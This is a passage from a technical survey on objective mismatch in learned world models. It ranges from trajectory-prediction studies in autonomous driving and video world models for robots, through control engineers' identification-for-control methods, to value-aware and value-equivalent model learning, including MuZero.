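Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight predictors in an interactive traffic simulator with two planners, using 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. Displacement error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors were associated with better driving, though that trend could be chance. When they measured error during the simulated drives instead, lower error was strongly correlated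 with better driving. The car's path is fixed in a recording, but in the simulator the forecasts influence how the car drives, other drivers respond, and the predictor faces situations that are not in the recording. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the disparity to this effect with one planner and 70% with the other.

Computing time also mattered. When the planner had to keep up with real time, the best predictor was the rule that everyone keeps moving at their current velocity. It scored 0.75, against 0.64 for LaneGCN, a neural network that uses a road map. The rule runs in a thousandth of a second, which leaves the planner more time to search.

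Safety is only one part of these scores. Because one planner rarely caused a real collision, Tran and colleagues measured the share of time steps in which another road user was less than 1 m away, then averaged this with speed and smoothness. A fast car that passes people closely can therefore get the same score as a slower one that gives them room.

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) reported collisions separately in *Closing the Loop*. They chose 50 scenes in which the car had to interact with others, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, and ran each predictor with two planners. The simple planner considers only the most likely forecast, while the contingency planner prepares for several at once. The table gives the displacement error in these scenes, for the best of up to six forecasts, and the number of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision.

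| Predictor | Forecast error (m) | Collisions, simple planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 7 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 8 | 1 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 7 | 4 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 | 7 | 2 |
| Rules of motion only (two versions) | 2.93 / 1.52 | 9 | 2 |

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of predictor. Even with perfect forecasts, the simple planner collided in six scenes, so better prediction alone could not have made it safe. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had one collision and the full MTR had four, although MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters and a slightly larger error. But a difference of three scenes out of 50 could easily be luck. The table therefore shows only that a small gain in accuracy does not reliably reduce collisions,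 not that accuracy has no effect on them.

Forecasts were also less accurate in the 50 interactive scenes, where they mattered most. Wayformer's error was 0.87 m there, compared with 0.57 m on a broad sample from the same data source. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this partly to rare events and partly to the planner's influence on what the predictor sees. Their simulated traffic replayed recordings and did not react to the car, so the study leaves out much of the effect that Tran and colleagues found to be dominant. Bouzidi and colleagues also think forecasts jumping around from one moment to the next explain Autobot's low overall scores with the simple planner, but Tran and colleagues found only a weak relation between such jumps and driving performance.

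A similar disagreement appears when developers score the car's own planned path instead of its forecasts of other road users. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from episodes that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 m from a human driver's path, compared with 2.0 m for plans from completed episodes.

### World models that generate video

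Many recent world models generate video of what a robot's camera would see, and their developers often report image-quality scores. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this another case of objective mismatch. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested such models by letting agents plan with them in four kinds of simulated task. Good-looking video did not guarantee success, but in a task where the agent had to identify a partly hidden object, success rose with what they call controllability, computed from how closely the predicted view matches the true one.

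Controllability in this sense is a form of prediction accuracy, so the experiment suggests that accuracy about the consequences of actions is a better guide than visual appeal. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on recordings labelled with actions, success at identifying objects rose from 58% to 63%, and success at navigating to a place shown in a picture rose from 38% to 45%. For robot arms, the best model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts.

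Two benchmarks also show that generated videos can look good without being useful for robotics. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited improvement on measures specific to robots. For *MiraBench* (2026), annotators rated 60% of 210 generated robot videos good or excellent for quality of motion, but only 21% for making sense overall. In some of the smoothest videos, the robot never moved its gripper towards the target.

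*ProWorld* (2026) is a strong counterexample. Its developers ran robot policies inside the model and compared their success rates there with their success rates in reality. Over 12 pairs of policy and task, the correlation was 0.95, which is high enough to choose between policies. Two other world models reached only 0.33 and 0.67. The predicted success rates themselves were less reliable. According to the developers' fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 19% of the time in the model. Before they added recordings of failures to the training data, it would have been 26%. A model can thus rank policies almost perfectly and still be too optimistic about the worst of them, which is a problem when failure rates must stay below a limit.

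### Did any of these studies measure violations?

Some of the driving and video studies measured harm, but none set a cost limit and checked whether model errors led the agent to exceed it. Bouzidi and colleagues came closest by counting collisions. Zhang and colleagues reported success and path length but no measure of safety.

The most direct evidence linking prediction error to a hazard comes from a small grid task in *Not All Errors Matter*, where a colour indicated which of two goals was deadly. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the model's prediction of that colour, the agent walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes and ran out of time in 8 more. Total prediction error did not distinguish these episodes from the successful ones. The 82% success rate counts deaths and timeouts alike as failures, so it does not show how often the agent died.

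The survey *Towards Safe World Models* proposes a better test. For every candidate plan, Wang and colleagues would record the predicted reward, cost, constraint status and smallest safety margin beside the values from a trusted reference, then check whether the differences changed the chosen action. They would also vary how common hazards are and report how often the agent exceeds its cost budget.

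## What did control engineers learn about fitting a model for its controller?

Control engineers ran into objective mismatch about thirty years before Lambert and colleagues named it. They call fitting a model to recorded inputs and outputs "system identification", and since the 1960s they have mostly used maximum likelihood or least-squares methods derived from it. According to *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005), until the late 1980s engineers usually fitted the best model they could, then designed the controller as if that model were the real system.

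According to Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, most researchers in the 1970s assumed that their model class contained the true system, and asked when the estimate would converge to it. From about 1978 some of them treated the model as an approximation instead, and by the mid-1980s they had formulas for how its errors would be distributed. An engineer with such formulas can try to move the errors to where they do little harm. Around 1990 researchers began to apply this idea to models meant for designing controllers, calling it "identification for control". By one estimate, about 1,500 papers on it appeared over the next twelve years.

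### A wrong model that gives the right controller

Gevers's first example is easiest to picture as a heated room. Let $y$ be how many degrees warmer the room is than the air outside, and $u$ the power of the heater. Heat leaks out, so the temperature changes at a rate of $u-y$ degrees per hour. Engineers call the system under control the plant, and write this one as the transfer function $1/(s+1)$, the ratio of output to input. Here $s$ stands for "the rate of change of", so $(s+1)y=u$. The model is $1/s$, a room that never loses heat. If the heater runs at a constant power of 1, the real room settles at 1 degree, but the model predicts that the temperature keeps rising by 1 degree every hour.

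Now add a thermostat that sets $u=K(r-y)$, where $r$ is the target temperature and $K$ is the feedback gain, the strength of the reaction to a given error. The temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature, which is why engineers call this a closed loop. Substituting the thermostat's rule into the two equations gives the transfer functions from target to temperature:

$$\text{real room: }\ \frac{K}{s+1+K}\qquad\qquad\text{model: }\ \frac{K}{s+K}$$

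| Gain | Room settles at (share of target) | Time to get 63% of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| $K=1$, real room | 0.50 | 30 minutes |
| $K=1$, model | 1.00 | 60 minutes |
| $K=100$, real room | 0.99 | 35.6 seconds |
| $K=100$, model | 1.00 | 36 seconds |

The model is useless at the low gain, but at the high gain the two loops are almost identical, because the 1 that represents the leak is negligible beside 100. So the same model can be good or bad, depending on the controller.

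A model that predicts well can also lead to an unstable controller. Suppose the heater and the thermometer each add a lag of three minutes, and a new model, $1/(s+1)$, includes the leak but leaves out the lags. When the heater is switched to a constant power of 1, the model's prediction is never off by more than 0.1 degrees. The loop is stable at any gain in the model, but in the real room any gain above about 44 produces temperature swings that keep growing. For a linear plant like this one, Gevers (2001) says in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* that the model must be very accurate around the crossover frequency, roughly the frequency of the fastest changes the loop can still follow, but its steady-state error can be huge.

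Crude models also work on some real hardware. Witrant, Landau and Vaillant (2023), in *Teaching data-driven control*, fitted a two-parameter model to each of eight car throttle valves, whose friction and springs make them strongly nonlinear. The controllers designed from these models made the valves respond much as intended, most closely with the higher-gain design. But the valves differed so much that a controller tuned for one could not simply be reused on another.

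### How a model error reaches the loop

Let $G$ be the plant, $\hat G$ the model and $K$ the controller, which may now be a transfer function itself. The designed loop is the controller connected to the model, and the achieved loop is the same controller connected to the plant. They correspond to a policy's performance inside a world model and in reality. Their difference is

$$\frac{GK}{1+GK}-\frac{\hat GK}{1+\hat GK}=\frac{(G-\hat G)\,K}{(1+GK)(1+\hat GK)}.$$

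The right-hand side comes from putting both fractions over a common denominator. The terms containing $G\hat G$ cancel, leaving the model error $G-\hat G$ multiplied by a weight that is small wherever the feedback is strong. In the heated room, the steady-state model error is infinite because the model's temperature never stops rising, but the loops differ there by only $1/(1+K)$, or about 0.01 at a gain of 100.

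Any signal is a sum of slow and fast oscillations, and a linear plant scales and delays each of them separately. The weight therefore specifies how much the model error matters at each frequency. Ordinary least squares uses a different weight, set by whatever oscillations the recorded input happens to contain. Gevers shows how to make the two agree. Suppose a controller $K_0$ was running while the data were recorded, and ignore noise. With plenty of data, least squares then minimises

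$$\int |G-\hat G|^2\;\left|\frac{K_0}{1+GK_0}\right|^2\;|D|^2\,\Phi_r\;d\omega,$$

where $\Phi_r$ is the power of the target signal at frequency $\omega$ and $D$ is a filter that the engineer applies to the prediction errors before squaring them. If $K_0=K$ and the engineer chooses the filter so that $|D|^2\Phi_r=1/|1+\hat GK|^2$, the expression under the integral is exactly the squared difference between the two loops. An ordinary prediction loss then measures what the controller needs.

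Closed-loop data help because the factor $1/(1+GK_0)$ contains the unknown plant, so an engineer cannot compute it in advance. Running the plant under feedback applies the factor to the data. An open-loop experiment, in which the input does not depend on the output, could produce the same weighting only if the engineer already knew what input to send.

### The right weighting depends on the answer

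The recipe needs data recorded under the controller $K$ and a filter that contains the model $\hat G$, but the engineer has to fit $\hat G$ before designing $K$. Several research groups noticed this circularity in the early 1990s, and all responded by iterating. They ran the current controller, recorded data, fitted a model with a filter based on the previous model, designed a new controller and repeated the process. An agent that refits its world model after each round of data from its latest policy follows much the same loop.

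Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers found in 1995 that these schemes do not in general converge to the best performance that the model class allows. To see why, let $f(\theta,\varphi)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on data recorded under a controller designed from parameters $\varphi$. Each round holds $\varphi$ at its old value and minimises over $\theta$. If the process settles, then

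$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}=0\quad\text{at }\varphi=\theta,\qquad\text{whereas the best model satisfies}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\varphi}=0.$$

The second term is how the model affects the data through the controller, which fitting on fixed data leaves out. Methods that train the model and policy together, or through a differentiable planner, try to account for the model's effect on the controller.

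The schemes were still popular in practice. Process engineers liked that they could use data from normal operation, and Gevers reports that most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Divergence typically occurred only when engineers kept iterating after those rounds, so they learned to change the controller cautiously.

The 1995 result also led to a method that uses no model. Iterative feedback tuning estimates the gradient of the control objective from up to three experiments on the real plant and uses it to adjust the controller directly. At the chemical company Solvay, six rounds reduced the measured objective for temperature control in a distillation column from 0.80 to 0.14, although it rose to 1.00 in the second round because of an abnormal disturbance. The proof of convergence assumes that every intermediate controller keeps the plant stable. This isn't guaranteed for a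 robot learning among people, and the robot would have to try each of those controllers on them.

*Smart Predict-Then-Control* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) proposes scoring a model by the control it produces, and tests this on a simulated quadrotor following a path in wind. The model fitted for prediction had the lowest one-step error, 0.0015, but the quadrotor strayed from the path by 0.199 m (root mean square). After refinement, the prediction error rose to 0.0026 and the tracking error fell to 0.060 m. The comparison favors the refined version, which also received a wind forecast, and it used only three random seeds. Simply adding a control penalty to the prediction loss made tracking worse, at 0.376 m. The paper's theory covers only control without constraints, because the planned action may no longer vary smoothly with the model once a constraint starts to bind.

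### Which data certify a safe gain?

So far the trouble has been bias, the error that remains when the model class is too simple. Even with the right model class, a finite record leaves the parameters uncertain, and Gevers describes a simulated experiment on how this affects stability. The plant is

$$y_t=1.4\,y_{t-1}-0.45\,y_{t-2}+u_{t-1}+0.25\,u_{t-2}+e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is random noise. With feedback $u_t=r_t-Ky_t$, a positive gain keeps the loop stable as long as $0.45+0.25K<1$, so the true limit is $K=2.2$. The engineer knows the form of the equation but not the four coefficients, and must find the largest gain that is safe.

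From 1,000 samples, least squares gives an estimate of the coefficients and a region around it that contains the true ones with 95% probability. The engineer then certifies the largest gain that stabilises every model in that region. The experiment collected data in two ways, with 100 runs of each. In open loop, where the input was random noise, the certified gain averaged 1.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. In closed loop, with a gain of 1 and a random target signal, it averaged 2.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. On average, certification excluded well over a third of the usable range with open-loop data and about 7% with closed-loop data.

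Both experiments made the output vary by the same amount, which is a fair basis for comparison in a factory where variation spoils the product. However, the variance of the input works out at about 65 in closed loop and 1 in open loop. Feedback holds the output steady enough for the engineer to vary the input much more, and some of the closed-loop advantage must come from that. The certification is also fallible, because in up to one run in twenty the region misses the true coefficients, and the certified gain may then be too high.

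### From one model to a set of models

The gain experiment uses the logic of robust control, a theory from the 1980s that replaces the single best model with a set $\mathcal D$ of possible ones. The designer chooses the controller whose worst performance over the set is best:

$$\min_K\ \max_{G\in\mathcal D}\ J(G,K),$$

where $J$ is the control cost. For the hospital robot, the corresponding rule would be to keep the expected constraint cost below $d$ in every model of the set. If the set for the braking car contains decelerations from 2 to 8 m/s², the car plans for 2 and never overruns. If the recorded data contain no ice and the set stops at 7, the guarantee is worth nothing on ice.

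Early robust control took its sets of possible plants from prior assumptions. In the 1990s, researchers learned to estimate these sets from data, and argued about whether it was good enough for a set to contain the true plant only with high probability. Gevers thought this argument was unimportant, since a loop that is stable with 99% probability is just as acceptable as one "guaranteed" stable by error bounds that nobody can verify. He was more critical of work that produced error bounds without considering how the controller would use them. A set can contain the true plant and still be so wide in directions that matter for control that no controller performs acceptably on every plant in it.

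By 2005, nobody had settled what makes an uncertainty set suitable for control. One proposal was that many controllers should work for every model in the set, but having many acceptable controllers does not make it easier to find a satisfactory one. Another was that a controller's worst performance over the set should be close to its performance on the central model, but how close they are depends on the controller.

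### Choosing experiments for the controller

The shape of the uncertainty set depends on the experiment, so researchers returned to experiment design, which had been an active subject in the 1970s. Classical designs shrink the set's total volume, while control-oriented designs shrink it in the directions that affect the controller. According to *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021), experiments that minimise the largest error in the model can do arbitrarily worse for control than experiments designed for the task. Gevers also describes experimenting only until the set is small enough to guarantee the required performance.

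Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, made the trade-off precise for linear plants with noisy, partial measurements and a quadratic control cost. With $N$ recorded trajectories, once $N$ is large enough, every learning method has an excess control cost of at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(H\,\mathcal I^{-1}\big)}{N}$$

on some plant close to the one in question. The matrix $H$ measures how fast the control cost rises when the engineer designs the controller for slightly wrong parameters, and $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information in the data. A parameter is therefore a problem if the cost is sensitive to it and the data reveal little about it. Fitting by likelihood and then designing the controller gives the same expression in the long run, with ½ in place of ¼. So if the model class is right, changing the loss can gain at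 most a factor of two, and better data can gain far more. This agrees with what Ge and colleagues proved for likelihood training in general.

The sensitivity can be extreme. In one example, a single number $\sigma$ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. Reducing it by a factor of 100 makes the excess cost from learning about 1,000 times larger, while the cost of the optimal controller hardly changes. A low penalty on effort and clean measurements lead to an aggressive controller that is close to instability, so small model errors raise the cost sharply. If the engineer also fixes one coefficient of the actuator at a slightly wrong value, the same sensitivity multiplies the square of that error, and more data cannot remove the resulting cost.

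Lee and colleagues also qualify the advice to use closed-loop data. Suppose a plant follows $y_{t+1}=ay_t+bu_t$ plus noise, and the controller always sets $u_t=-0.5\,y_t$. The data determine only $a-0.5b$. A plant with $a=1$ and $b=1$ produces the same data as one with $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, where the input has no effect. The remedy is to add random probing to the input, as the moving target signal did in the gain experiment.

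Experiment design now extends to some nonlinear plants. In *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024) bound the excess cost of their method by the difficulty of control times the difficulty of identification, divided by the number of exploration rounds. Engineers must still know the form of the plant's equation, but not its parameters. The bound also excludes costs during exploration, so it would not reflect an accident in an experiment, although engineers can restrict which experiments are allowed.

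### What carries over to learned world models?

Three pieces of advice for fitting transfer functions also apply to neural networks. The loss should reflect how model errors change the behaviour of the closed loop. Some of the data should come from a policy close to the one the agent will use, with enough variation in its actions to separate their effect from everything else. A safety claim should hold for every model that is plausible given the data.

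The proofs carry over less well to world models. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) lists assumptions that engineers often leave unstated when they model from data, including that the plant is linear and has a known finite dimension, and that the data are adequate. The proofs rely heavily on linearity. If doubling the input always doubles the response, engineers can use tests with small inputs to predict how the plant reacts to large ones. Tyres grip up to a point and then slide, so engineers can predict little about an emergency stop from gentle braking. A world model's errors also depend on the robot's state, and a weight for each frequency cannot express that.

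The uncertainty region in the gain experiment relied on knowing the form of the equation. Gevers said in 2005 that the new results on experiment design all assumed a model class containing the true plant, and that doing without this assumption would be "a real challenge". For neural networks, a common substitute is to train several networks on the same data, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But the truth may lie outside the range of their predictions, and the networks may all be wrong in the same way about states absent from that data.

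The goals also differ, since most of this work aims to minimise an average squared error or keep the loop stable, and a stable loop can still exceed a cost limit. High-gain feedback made the absurd model of the room acceptable because a thermostat can correct an overshoot a minute later. Such correction is of little use to the hospital robot at the moment of contact, because it cannot undo a collision.

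Researchers have recently tried to recover some of the old guarantees by building known physics into neural models. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, survey three ways to give a model a known physical property: choosing a network structure that guarantees it, adding a penalty to the loss, or imposing a hard constraint during training. One such property is dissipativity, which means roughly that a system cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. Many methods for proving that a controller is stable depend on dissipativity, and they argue that keeping it is worth a somewhat larger training error. Built-in physics narrows the set of possible models but does not replace data from states at the limit, because a dissipative model of a car can still have the wrong friction on ice.

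## What is value equivalence?

Control engineers weight a model's errors by their effect on the feedback loop, and a similar approach in reinforcement learning weights them by their effect on value. An agent that plans by computing values uses its transition model only to average a value function over the possible next states. *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) called likelihood training "an overkill" for this purpose and proposed value-aware model learning, in which the loss penalises only errors that change this average.

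### Penalising errors in value

Suppose the engineer already knows the value function $V$. In state $s$, after action $a$, a model $\hat p$ makes the value error

$$e_V(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V(s'),$$

and the value-aware loss is the average of $e_V^2$ over the recorded states and actions. If the model confuses two next states that have the same value, the error is zero. The hospital robot's model could put a parked trolley on the wrong side of a wide corridor without any penalty, as long as the robot gets past equally fast on either side.

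In practice the engineer does not know $V$, because the agent needs the model to compute it. This is the same circularity that control engineers met in the 1990s. The 2017 method deals with it by preparing for the worst. It takes a set $\mathcal F$ of functions that the agent might use as its value function, and at each state and action it charges the model for the largest error that any of them produces:

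$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\max_{V\in\mathcal F}\,e_V(s,a)^2\Big].$$

*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) compares this with likelihood. If no function in $\mathcal F$ exceeds $V_{\max}$ in size, then $|e_V|\le V_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that likelihood training reduces. As with the simulation lemma, the guarantee requires a very accurate model. To guarantee a value error of at most 1% of $V_{\max}$, the divergence must be at most 0.00005. The value error can also be small when the divergence is huge. In Farahmand's extreme example, $\mathcal F$ contains only constant functions, so every model has zero value error, however wrong its predictions.

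The worst case is hard to compute unless $\mathcal F$ has a simple structure, such as weighted sums of fixed features. Farahmand's iterative version avoids it by using the value estimate that the agent has at the time. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a rough estimate $V_0$ and improves it in rounds. In round $k$ it needs the model only to average $V_k$ correctly, so the iterative method refits the model to do that:

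$$\hat p_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\hat p}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(V_k(s_i')-\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\Big)^2 .$$

The agent uses the new model to compute $V_{k+1}$, and the next round begins. Farahmand proved that, with high probability, the squared value error in each round is at most that of the best model in the class plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The proof assumes fresh, independent data in every round. Because each model is fitted to one value function, it may be inaccurate for the next.

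### Equivalence for a set of policies and functions

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models make no value error at all. Their definition uses the one-step recursion for value, with any function $v$ in place of the true value function:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],\qquad a\sim\pi,\ s'\sim p.$$

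This update is called the Bellman operator. Write $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ for the same update computed with the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

Grimm and colleagues illustrate the idea with three states. An agent earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives in $s_1$. From $s_2$ and $s_3$, every action takes it straight back to $s_1$. In $s_1$ it has two actions, left and right, which lead to the three states with the probabilities in the first row of the table. The available model is too simple to represent both actions, because it always gives $s_1$ and $s_3$ the same probability.

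| | Left: $s_1,\ s_2,\ s_3$ | Right: $s_1,\ s_2,\ s_3$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Left |
| Likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Right |
| Value-equivalence model | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Left |

Likelihood training learns the exact probability of $s_2$ and splits the remaining probability evenly. This halves the model's estimate of the chance that *left* leads back to $s_1$, so the planner picks *right*. It then earns a reward on five out of eight steps, whereas *left* would have earned one on five out of seven.

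The third model is trained for value equivalence with the single function $v=(1,0,0)$, which is 1 in $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere. Only the probability of $s_1$ now matters, and this model class can get no closer to 0.6 than 0.5, which is enough to make left look better. The model still predicts very poorly. After left, it assigns probability 0.5 to $s_3$, which never happens, and 0 to $s_2$, which happens 40% of the time, so the recorded data would have a likelihood of zero. The mistake is harmless because $s_2$ and $s_3$ are equally good, though it might not be if one of them had a constraint cost.

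If going left led back to $s_1$ with probability 0.5 or less, the simple model could match that probability exactly. Likelihood training could still miss the right setting, because it would keep matching the probability of $s_2$.

### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Without the restriction on the model, $v=(1,0,0)$ alone requires the left action from $s_1$ to have a 0.6 chance of reaching $s_1$, but the model can split the other 0.4 between $s_2$ and $s_3$ in any way. Adding a second function, $(0,1,0)$, fixes the probability of $s_2$ at 0.4. Since probabilities sum to 1, the probability of $s_3$ must be 0, so only the true probabilities are acceptable.

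Value equivalence also depends on the policies in $\Pi$. Suppose $\Pi$ contains just one policy, which chooses left and right with equal probability. The model then only has to be right about the two actions' average effect, so a model that swaps their effects is still value equivalent. A planner using that model would choose right, the worse action.

Each pair of a policy and a function imposes one equation per state, so $m$ policies and $k$ functions impose $mk$ equations per state, as long as none is redundant. One policy per action covers all policies, because any policy is a mixture of actions. A model that is right for two functions is also right for every weighted sum of them. In an environment with 68 states, 67 suitable functions and one policy per action are therefore enough to rule out all transition probabilities except the true ones. If the model class does not contain the true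 model, it then contains no acceptable model.

Value equivalence is therefore useful only if the agent can manage with fewer functions, as some can. For example, an agent whose value estimates are always weighted sums of ten features needs a model that averages those ten features correctly. Grimm and colleagues point out that even a perfect model would not serve that agent better.

### Small models trained for value

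Grimm and colleagues then compared value equivalence with likelihood, using models that were too small to be accurate. In Four Rooms, an agent crosses a grid of 68 squares to reach a rewarding corner, and some of its moves go in a random direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, it slides a paddle under a falling ball. For both tasks, the team recorded a million transitions from an agent acting at random. They limited each model by giving it a small number of clusters. The model assigns the current state to these clusters and then predicts the next state from them, so the rank of its transition matrix is at most the number of clusters.

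The value-equivalence models led to better policies than the likelihood models at every size tested, and the advantage was largest for the smallest models. But the first set of experiments somewhat favored value equivalence because it used the true value functions of randomly generated policies. Computing those requires the true transition probabilities, which an agent in the real world does not have.

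A second set used only functions that the agent could represent. For Catch, these were groups of similar states. For cart-pole, a version of the pole-balancing task, the team drew five new random neural networks at each training step and used a neural world model with rank-limited layers. Value equivalence again did much better than predicting the next state. The results support the claim that a small model should use its capacity for value, at least when success is measured by reward.

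### Proper value equivalence

The definition leaves the engineer to choose the functions, and an arbitrary choice can demand accuracy that no plan needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed this choice. If an agent applies $\mathcal T_\pi$ over and over, the result approaches the true value function $V^\pi$, whatever function it started from. They therefore require agreement only at the end of the process. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

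$$\tilde V^\pi=V^\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

where $\tilde V^\pi$ is the value of the policy inside the model.

A model can meet this condition without being perfect, even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In the three-state example, $s_2$ and $s_3$ have the same value under any policy, since both lead to $s_1$. A model can therefore give every policy its correct value and still be wrong about how often each of the two states occurs. Grimm and colleagues found a model of Four Rooms in which the agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment does not allow, but the errors balanced out and every policy still had its correct value.

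A model is sufficient for optimal planning if it gives the true value of every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With reward alone, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal (a cost limit can change this), so the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. Leaving out even one policy breaks this guarantee, because if that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may choose another.

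Requiring a model to be value equivalent only for deterministic policies also leaves more models to choose from than requiring it for randomised policies too. When Grimm and colleagues limited the rank of models for Four Rooms, training for deterministic policies gave better plans as the models became smaller. But even this small environment, with four actions and 68 states, has $4^{68}$, or about $10^{41}$, deterministic policies, which is too many for any training procedure to go through one by one.

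### What MuZero learns to predict

MuZero, a program that reached top performance in chess, Go and Atari games, is the best-known example of a model trained in this spirit. It encodes the current situation as a vector $z^0$, an internal state with no prescribed meaning. A learned transition function then takes the actions that the program really took and produces $z^1,\dots,z^K$. From each of these internal states, MuZero predicts the reward, the value and the policy. Leaving out the policy, Grimm and colleagues write a simplified version of the loss as

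$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2+\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the recorded reward. The value target $V_{t+k}$ is the sum of the next $n$ recorded rewards and the value that MuZero's tree search over possible continuations assigns to the state reached after them. The full loss also trains the predicted policy to match the search's choices. No term compares a predicted observation with a real one, so the loss doesn't require $z^k$ to contain enough information to draw the next screen.

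In 2020, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero may do well because it covers many policies and many functions. In 2021, they proved a narrower result, which covers only the policy that is collecting the data. For that policy, MuZero's loss, times a constant, is at least as large as a squared loss for proper value equivalence, so making MuZero's loss small also makes the other loss small. The proof assumes that the search returns the same values as the value network, and that the largest value error is at most a fixed multiple of the average one.

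Optimal planning needs correct values for all deterministic policies, so this result does not guarantee that MuZero plans well. Only experiments can show how accurately its model estimates the values of other policies. To improve those estimates, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies with their estimated value functions and added a loss that also trains the model on them. On 57 Atari games, this change improved the median score after 500 million frames by a small but significant amount.

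### When the loss favours certainty

The value-aware loss compares two averages, but implementations often estimate the model's average from a single sample. A model trained this way can leave out unlikely outcomes, even with unlimited data.

Suppose the hospital robot is approaching the blind corner again. The corridor beyond is clear with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1. A clear corridor has a reward value of 1, and a blocked one has a value of 0. The model assigns probability $q$ to a blocked corridor, so its average value is $1-q$, while the true average is 0.9. The value-aware loss is the squared difference, $(q-0.1)^2$, which is zero at the correct answer, $q=0.1$.

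Now let the program draw one next state $\hat s'$ from the model and compare its value with that of one recorded next state $s'$. The squared difference is 1 if one corridor is clear and the other blocked, and 0 otherwise. Its average is

$$0.1\,(1-q)+0.9\,q\;=\;0.1+0.8\,q .$$

This is smallest at $q=0$, so the best model by this measure never predicts a blocked corridor. It scores 0.10, while the correct model scores 0.18. Splitting the average into parts shows why:

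$$0.1+0.8\,q=\underbrace{(q-0.1)^2}_{\text{value-aware loss}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance of the model}}+\underbrace{0.09}_{\text{variance of the world}} .$$

The last term does not depend on the model, but the middle one does, and it disappears if the model is deterministic. Averaging over $k$ samples from the model only divides the middle term by $k$. The best $q$ is still zero with five samples or fewer, and about 0.056 with ten.

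*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that this happens across a family of losses that includes MuZero's. The paper calls such a loss uncalibrated, meaning that minimizing it can select a wrong model even when the correct one is available. The abstract describes the losses as uncalibrated "as normally used", which is too broad, because the fault comes from randomness in the model, not in the environment, and most programs of this kind, including the original MuZero, use a deterministic model.

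A deterministic model can handle the blind corner if its internal states form a continuum. It can then predict a state between clear and blocked, to which the value function assigns 0.9, although no real corridor is in that state. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a suitable prediction exists for one step ahead if the state space is connected and the functions involved are continuous, but they did not prove that training will find it.

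For stochastic models, they correct the loss by subtracting the unwanted variance. The program draws at least two next states from the model, averages their values, and uses the spread between them to estimate the variance:

$$\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}V(\hat s'_j)-V(s')\Big)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{k},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of $V(\hat s')$ under the model. On average, the middle term disappears and the smallest loss is again at $q=0.1$. The correction is cheap because the program can draw as many samples from its own model as it likes.

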